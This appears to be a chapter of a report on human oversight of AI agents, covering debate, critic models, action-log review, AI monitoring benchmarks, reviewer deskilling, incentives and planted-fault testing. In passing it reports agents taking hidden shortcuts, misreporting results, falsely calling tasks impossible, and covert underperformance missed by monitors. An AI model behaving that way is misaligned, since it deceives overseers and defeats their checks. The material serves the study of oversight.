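*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results on debate, which depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer. Khan and colleagues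 also got good results with hidden texts in 2024. When debaters had no extra information, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments had 507 human participants and covered unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

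The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes raised accuracy to 62.5%, but letting the judges discuss the debate before voting brought no further gain.

The single adviser was also a weak alternative, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant would normally argue for the answer it considers right. *Confirmation bias* found no overall advantage for other forms of help over this kind of open advice from a strong model. In 2025 its authors knew of no published test with human judges in which a more elaborate method had beaten open advice from a modern leading model. A short debate didn't help DeepMind's fact-checkers either.

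Even when debate helps people, an AI judge may do better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges given human-like profiles were right 78.5%. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges, some of which became less accurate. Researchers also use debate to produce training signals without a person, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

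Debate seems most promising for reviewing an agent when the AIs can read material that the reviewer has no time to read. In the expense case, one AI could quote an exemption from the company's policy, and the other could point out that the two new hotel entries add up to the amount of the rejected bill. The reviewer could check both claims. Debating the museum's question about whether "the next 30 days" includes today would waste time, since the manager can just answer it.

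### How independent the critic is

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that when an agent reviewed agent-written code, it was reviewing its own work 94% of the time.

A critic can be useful even when it shares a model with the AI it checks. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, and CriticGPT still caught many bugs in ChatGPT's code. But people had planted some of those bugs and had already noticed the others, so these tests provide little evidence about mistakes that the model makes on its own and that people also miss. A model may also rate its own work too highly. Shen and colleagues note that earlier research on AI judges found a bias of this kind.

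Using a different model is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared these ways of reviewing the same changes:

| Reviewers | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.6 Sol review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Reviews from three different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% |

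Mixing models did no better than running one model three times. The reviewers were not judging their own code, though, so the test couldn't show whether using a different model avoids a model's favouritism towards its own code. However, Carro and colleagues found that discussion among AI judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but not in panels made up of one model.

Two different models can still make the same mistake if both rely on the same false statement. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated that it worked as intended. Changing what the critic sees could help more here than using a different model. The critic could first review the code without the author's explanations, much as Anthropic's screening model does with actions, then read the explanations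 to learn what the author meant to do.

Better still, the critic can test what the code does. AI reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps, but doing so sometimes helped. On one task, Claude Opus 5 built a small test that proved a required file was missing from the finished program. A reviewer can repeat such a test, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the test.

The best protection against invented faults is to have the critic make claims that a person can check, even when the critic and the agent are the same model. This doesn't protect against faults that the critic never reports. To find those, the reviewer needs a critic that has different information and is perhaps a different model, and some time to look at parts of the work that no critic has mentioned.

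## Reviewing finished work from long records

Some faults leave no sign in the finished work, so neither a critic nor a person will find them by examining it. Data & Society recorded an example during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The usual method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures, but the agent used the data from a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the researchers accepted as correct. They discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

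### What an action log contains

The action log contains the evidence for how an agent reached its answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log can include: the user's instructions, the agent's replies and written reasoning, the commands it ran, their results, and details such as times and error codes. Commands and their results deserve more trust than the agent's reasoning and progress reports, because they are direct evidence of what happened and the rest is only the agent's own account.

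Even a trivial task can produce a long log. Data & Society describes a team of five agents asked to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a much larger job, in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper and delegated parts of it to other agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 17 working weeks to read it.

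Reading only the end of the log is risky, because the evidence for one problem may be in several places. In the expense example, a reviewer would have to connect the rejected hotel bill with the two smaller entries that came later. A keyword search would help only if the reviewer already suspected something.

An assistant can help in several ways. Suppose a family with two adults and children aged five and two plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year, and someone asks an agent how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The question comes from a Microsoft Research experiment. The entries below are invented, but they draw on what went wrong there.

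| Kind of help | What the reviewer might read |
|---|---|
| Summary | The agent looked up the price of annual passes, worked out the cost of four visits with daily tickets, and subtracted one from the other. |
| Link to the step behind a claim | The adult ticket price comes from the screenshot at step 6. |
| Comparison with the request | The agent did not find a ticket price for the five-year-old. |
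| Assumption | The family does not live in Washington State, where residents can get different prices. |
| Decision worth checking | The agent estimated the child's price and used it in the total. |

The summary would read just as well if every price were a guess. The other entries give the reviewer something to check.

### Three studies of people reading logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-using agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

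In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the ordinary log, which lists the plan, every action and many screenshots. In the attempts that finished, participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium answers wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

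The failed pizza order shows why a reviewer needs more than the agent's account. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

Participants found the log wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

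The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log was available with all three. The published percentages imply these counts:

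| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The flowchart did worst, probably because a sensible plan made people trust the result. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. The requirements list did best, and one participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. But it took the longest, and people using it went back to the full log more often because they struggled to see how the pieces fitted together.

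This comparison is only suggestive. Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder, and the best and worst displays differed by only six judgements.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements, assumptions and full log in one interface. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

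| | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 |
| Time taken when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the measure Vaccaro and colleagues used in their reviews. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that catching an error took less time with the new interface. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

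Participants were slightly more accurate with the new interface only because they stopped rejecting right answers, which they had done twice with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new interface, however, they were more confident about the errors they missed.

The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Checking each requirement against the website would avoid some of these wrong ticks. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

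### What twelve people can show

With so few participants, the true effects could be very different from these estimates. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time taken to catch an error, so the interface might save a great deal of time or none. For accuracy, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large benefit and a moderate harm are both possible. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

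Even these intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow. There were 13 catches but only twelve participants, so at least one participant was counted more than once, and two judgements by the same person tell us less than judgements by two people. The conditions were also unusual. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make this much effort in ordinary work.

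Small studies are more useful for learning how reviews fail than how often they fail. If even a few reviewers miss that a price is an estimate, the display should make estimates obvious. An organisation would need many more reviewers to find out whether a new display raised the share of errors they catch.

### Whether AI can find the decisions that matter

The Microsoft researchers prepared their lists by hand, which no organisation could do for every run. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues tested in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* whether models can find the decisions that belong on such a list. Their test, AgentMonBench, is about software and has three parts with 100 examples each.

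SpecGAP simulates an agent that filled gaps in its instructions with its own choices. The researchers took programs with detailed written requirements and deleted 484 of those requirements without changing the code. The assistant has to find important rules that the code follows but the written requirements no longer mention. One such rule might be how to score unanswered questions in a test, which could change who comes first.

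In SilentSwap, the document is complete but the code departs from it. Each program has five changes that its existing tests don't detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept any answer with a similar meaning. To confirm that each change affected the program's behaviour, the researchers wrote an extra test that the original code passed and the altered code failed. The assistant is told that there are five changes and has to find and explain them.

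FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to a coding agent's decision. The assistant gets the log up to just before the objection and must name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, citing one or two pieces of evidence. In one example, the agent's clean-up at the end of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also wrote software that reorganises the material before the assistant reads it. For a session log, it puts each request together with the actions and replies that followed, then groups these by task. Every item keeps a link to its source. The software uses fixed rules instead of a model, so it can't make up evidence, though it can leave some out.

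The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

| Test | What the assistant had to do | Average, original material | Average, reorganised | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing rules | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
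| SilentSwap | Explain the changes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Name the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Reorganising the material clearly helped models find changed code, but it helped them much less to understand what the changes meant. Even the best model scored about half marks for naming the decision that a user would object to.

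Longer logs were harder for the models. Three of them cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Reorganising the logs raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. The long sessions may have been harder for reasons other than length, but they are the ones where a reviewer most needs help.

Missing evidence explains only some of the failures. When the same three models failed on SpecGAP or SilentSwap, they had the relevant code in view in 69% to 81% of cases. A better search tool would not fix those failures, because the models had the right lines but didn't identify them as important.

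In the main test, every session contained a decision worth raising. In practice many don't, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test in which half the sessions needed no alert. With reorganised logs, GLM-5.3 raised an alert in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 94% and 84%, so a reviewer would learn very little from its alerts. If 10 sessions in 100 needed an alert, even GLM-5.3 would raise about 5 real alerts and 14 false ones.

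AgentMonBench tests assistants without a human reviewer, so it can't show whether people would make good use of the assistants' results. FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it contains no examples of problems the user would have missed, which are the most valuable ones for an assistant to find.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five research tasks based on real problems, running OpenAI's coding agent Codex once with the extra review and once without. In one task, Codex reported without the review that a check of an outside service had passed. With the review, it found that the check had reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service, and it corrected the report. This is more of a demonstration than a test, because the tasks were chosen for containing a known problem and each was run only once each way. OpenAI reported in *Covert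 underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that AI monitors can miss important behaviour in ordinary use.

### Searching many logs at once

Some problems become visible only across many runs. An agent may have a good reason to give up on one task, but it needs attention if it gives up on a fifth of them. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 153 session logs from a workshop where specialists who maintain scientific databases used Claude Code. The logs contained 5,816 uses of tools such as file readers and web searches, and the paper found some kind of failure in 75 sessions (49%).

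Dubois and colleagues explain how to run this kind of search. In their example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Reading a few logs suggested that some agents were refusing to do the work, so the researchers searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others worded differently. They then had a model read every log and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. The model chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. Checking its results also revealed agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and the researchers added this to their definition of refusal.

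Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so that accuracy is unlikely to carry over to subtler questions, such as whether an agent misled its user. Dubois and colleagues advise checking the model against human labels for each new question, and again whenever the model changes. They also recommend making it quote the passage that supports each finding, because models sometimes report things that are not in the log.

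The reviewer should also read some of the logs that the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 30 of 1,000 logs and the reviewer confirms 24 of them. The organisation then knows that six flags were false alarms, but not how many cases the model missed. If the reviewer also reads 50 of the other 970 logs at random and finds one more case, the best estimate is that the model missed about 19. The true number could be anywhere from one to about a hundred, so an organisation that needs a precise figure has to read many more logs.

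When reviewers don't know what to search for, a model can suggest categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) borrows a method that social scientists use to analyse interviews. The model labels each part of a log with the kind of behaviour it shows instead of describing the events. For example, if an agent keeps opening the same folder, a good label is "re-examines same ground without advancing". The same label could apply to an agent that keeps rereading one email, which would make the two cases easier to find together.

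Other tools let people explore the logs themselves. Docent has an AI assistant that answers questions about a collection of logs. Transect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, turns a long run into a timeline, with links from each label to the log. In the run that produced the machine-learning paper, Transect used a model to label each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of work. Only two received the label for forming hypotheses, while writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. A reviewer could see from this that the agent had put little effort into new ideas, which would be hard to tell from a polished paper.

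The model labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't show the labels are right. The low count of hypotheses could also be misleading, because each output got only one main label and the agent may have formed hypotheses while doing other work.

Checks against outside records avoid this difficulty. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the paper's references in three public databases and could not confirm 18 of 46. They could not confirm 4 of 69 references in a paper that people had written on the same problem. Missing entries don't prove that the agent invented the references, but they give the reviewer a short list to look up.

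### What review after the event cannot repair

The shortcut in the fruit fly analysis did little damage because the task was a test and the researchers still had the data, so they could run the analysis again. If the laboratory had used the result to plan its next experiment, reviewers could still have used the log to explain the mistake, but the weeks spent on the wrong experiment would have been lost.

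Another task at the same laboratory shows how an error can spread. The agent had to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The task can involve passing data between code written in Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Once somebody finds the mistake, moving the labels back is easy, but the laboratory also has to find and redo everything it calculated from them.

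A reviewer also cannot recover what the log never recorded. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, and in 558 of them the purpose remained unclear. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. Data & Society warns that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. An organisation therefore has to decide what to record before the agent starts.

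Some actions also have effects that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Sabouri and colleagues give this as one reason to involve people during the work, as PISTA does. A less demanding option is to let the agent finish but delay the effects. The agent can work on a copy of the data and leave its emails as drafts until someone has reviewed the log. The reviewer then has nearly all the evidence while there is still time to prevent harm.

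This doesn't always work, because agents sometimes have to act to learn what they need to know. The expense system rejected the hotel bill only after the agent submitted it, so a run that produced only drafts would not have revealed the problem. The organisation could let the first submission go ahead, but hold any second claim for the same bill until a person had seen the rejection. The email to the manager could wait until the end.

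## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

A briefing or action log helps only if the reviewer is paying attention and knows the work well enough to recognise a fault. Good assistance can weaken both attention and knowledge, because it leaves the reviewer less to do.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem comes from a psychologist, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It is mainly about the operators of industrial plants:

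1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator gets out of practice. Physical skills decline without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. After enough time spent monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
3. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.
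4. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. The hardest cases therefore go to a person who has had little recent practice, even on easy ones.

Watching an automated system is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble checking them.

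Some of this applies less to AI agents because, unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually wait at a permission prompt while the reviewer catches up. But the loss of practice applies just as much. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Similarly, many developers who now review agents' code learned by writing their own, but future reviewers may not learn that way.

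### Feeling sure and missing the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how reviewers' attention fails. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

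In the main study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the last two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

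Most participants did some checking of their own:

| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

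Smart glasses tracked where participants looked and a watch measured their heart rate and breathing, but neither reliably showed who would find the defect. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% where they missed it. They also took longer when they fixed it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although they probably spent some of that time on the repair. An organisation that judges attention by how much a reviewer clicks and types could easily rate the more attentive reviewers as less attentive.

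A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence.

### The shortcuts developers take

Many participants in that study trusted code because it passed the checks. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed do the same at work. After an agent finishes, they typically look at a list of the changes, start with the most important parts, and run tests. Many don't read the agent's reasoning, and some don't read all the code.

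The developers took other shortcuts besides treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did. They accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt reassured when the agents agreed.

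The developers took these shortcuts because they found code they hadn't written harder to understand, there was a lot of it, and each correction by the agent meant another review. They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many faults get through as a result.

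### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents overwhelm reviewers and also that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think developers should treat reviewers' needs as seriously as an agent's capabilities.

Their evidence shows that people over-rely on AI, that monitoring makes people less aware of what a system is doing, and that some people who hand work to AI lose skills or think less critically. Much of it concerns chatbots and older forms of automation. For coding agents, they rely partly on an interview study that Passi co-wrote with Dhanorkar and colleagues. None of the studies they describe follows reviewers of agents over months to see whether the reviewers get worse at their work.

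Mitchell and colleagues also infer what they call a potential feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve actions quickly, and developers may treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. That agent would learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, so reviewers would check even less. The loop is plausible because developers do train models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened.

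One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine offers results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people need judgement to use explanations, and that using AI weakens that judgement. The strength of this second reply depends on how good the evidence is that people lose skills when they use AI.

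### Measured losses and gains

The most direct evidence on whether AI assistance erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and software can mark possible ones on the screen. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that directly measured lost skill. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4% after it had come into routine use. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

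A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used the software. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
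| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' average rate suggests that they kept part of their gain, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. The three with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase, which raised the average. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a small rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with such software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six people.

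People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers did two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and half of the programmers had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library, all skills a reviewer needs. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster either.

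How much people learn with AI help seems to depend a good deal on how they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code had average scores between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who relied on the assistant to write or debug it averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, and the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked questions.

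Results from education follow a similar pattern. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised students' later unaided test scores. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 school students. Those with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

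Fan concludes that the evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. For the manager of a review team, new reviewers are probably the greater worry, because they may never learn to do the work they are supposed to judge.

### Why accuracy pay fails

Even a skilled reviewer may have little reason to look closely. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A reviewer who wants to earn the most for the least effort accepts the AI's answer when

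AI's chance of being right ≥ reviewer's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose the reviewer gains $1 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and considers the effort of checking equivalent to losing 20 cents. The last term is then 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.10. So a reviewer who would be right 85% of the time after checking should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time.

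Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies with 180 people who classified blurred images. One group got a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves. Many gamed it by choosing to "solve" an image and then submitting the AI's answer, and accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Another group got the bonus only when the AI was unsure. The share of AI answers they accepted without trying the image themselves fell from 51% to 20%, and accuracy rose to 65.3%, though they got through fewer images and found the work more demanding. The fall in acceptance is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers also report the change in accuracy as significant, but a difference of one percentage point with 60 people per group is weak evidence of an improvement.

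*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check catches half of the AI's errors and takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 5 percentage points, so a bonus of $10 per correct result just covers the effort. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus has to be $100, and at 0.1%, it has to be $1,000.

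Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so reviewers know where to look. A company could also pay reviewers for catching planted faults, since it controls how often those appear. But Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so the company should tell reviewers that some faults are planted.

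### What an organisation can do

Mitchell and colleagues list many procedures for protecting reviewers, but they offer them as proposals and report no trials of their own.

Limiting review load has the clearest rationale. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that breaks should come often. But neither result shows how long someone can review agents' actions well, or how long a break has to be.

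Rotating people between reviewing and other work should also reduce fatigue, but each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. A sensible time to change over is between tasks, and the outgoing reviewer should tell the next one about anything unresolved.

Having people work regularly without automation is an old idea. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. A team that reviews code could have people write and debug some of it without AI. The colonoscopy studies measured what happened after doctors used AI, but they didn't test whether scheduled practice prevents a loss of skill. Unaided work also lets managers see what people can still do on their own. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people did worse after the AI was removed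 than their results with it suggested.

Training should cover the specific mistakes the agent and the assistant tend to make. General warnings have a poor record. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions even when researchers had warned them. In another study, people who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. The study had no comparison group that went without results, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice.

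Reviewers also need the time and authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that managers drop targets that reward volume. In the expense case, the employee being reimbursed should not be the only person who approves the second hotel claim. Researchers have tested pay more directly than the other procedures, and the result supports rewarding effort where the AI is weak rather than everywhere.

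### How many reviewers it takes

None of this works if there are too few people. The number needed is:

actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ minutes each person reviews per hour

Suppose a company's agents take 6,000 actions an hour and a screening model passes 1% of them, or 60 an hour, to human reviewers. Reviewers spend a fifth of their time on unaided work. In the rest, they review for 40 minutes of each hour and use the other 20 for breaks and handovers, so each person reviews for an average of 32 minutes per hour. These figures are invented, but two of the review times below come from experiments.

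| Time per review | Review work per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, as in Yan's study | 8 minutes | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 240 minutes | 8 |
| 10.8 minutes, as when Dissanayake's participants fixed a silent defect | 648 minutes | 21 |

In practice, the company would need a few more people, because agents have to wait when several requests arrive at once.

If the company had only four reviewers, they would have 128 minutes an hour between them, or about two minutes per review. To keep reviews at four minutes, the company could slow its agents to 3,200 actions an hour. Or the screening model could pass on about 0.5% of actions instead of 1%, and either block the other actions it would have passed on or let them run without human review.

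## Testing whether the review works

A company that allows four minutes per review needs to know how many bad actions its reviewers catch in that time. Its records can't show this, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were bad. The company can find out by mixing planted faults, which are actions known to be bad, into the agents' real actions and counting how many of the faults the reviewers stop.

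### Figures that don't measure success

The approval rate is easy to collect but almost useless for testing whether the review works, because when bad actions are rare, a perfect reviewer approves nearly as many actions as one who approves everything without looking.

Time saved is an ambiguous measure because reviewers save time when the assistant finds the relevant facts for them, but also when they stop checking. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues took less time when they missed a silent defect than when they fixed one.

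Those programmers' confidence was no better as a guide. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they missed it. They then saw their results, but in the second round their confidence still averaged 3.94 when they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings mainly reflected how each person's checking varied from task to task. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare reviewers.

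### A test with planted faults

A basic test has six steps:

1. Before the test, write down what counts as a bad action, such as one that exceeds the request or breaks a company rule. Two people who know the work label every test item separately, and the organisation drops any item they disagree on.
2. Make the faults by altering real actions, preferably to repeat mistakes that the organisation's agents have already made. Give each fault a harmless twin that looks similar.
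3. Mix the faults and twins into ordinary work at a low rate. Reviewers know that the organisation plants faults, but not which items they are. The software prevents a planted fault from running if someone approves it.
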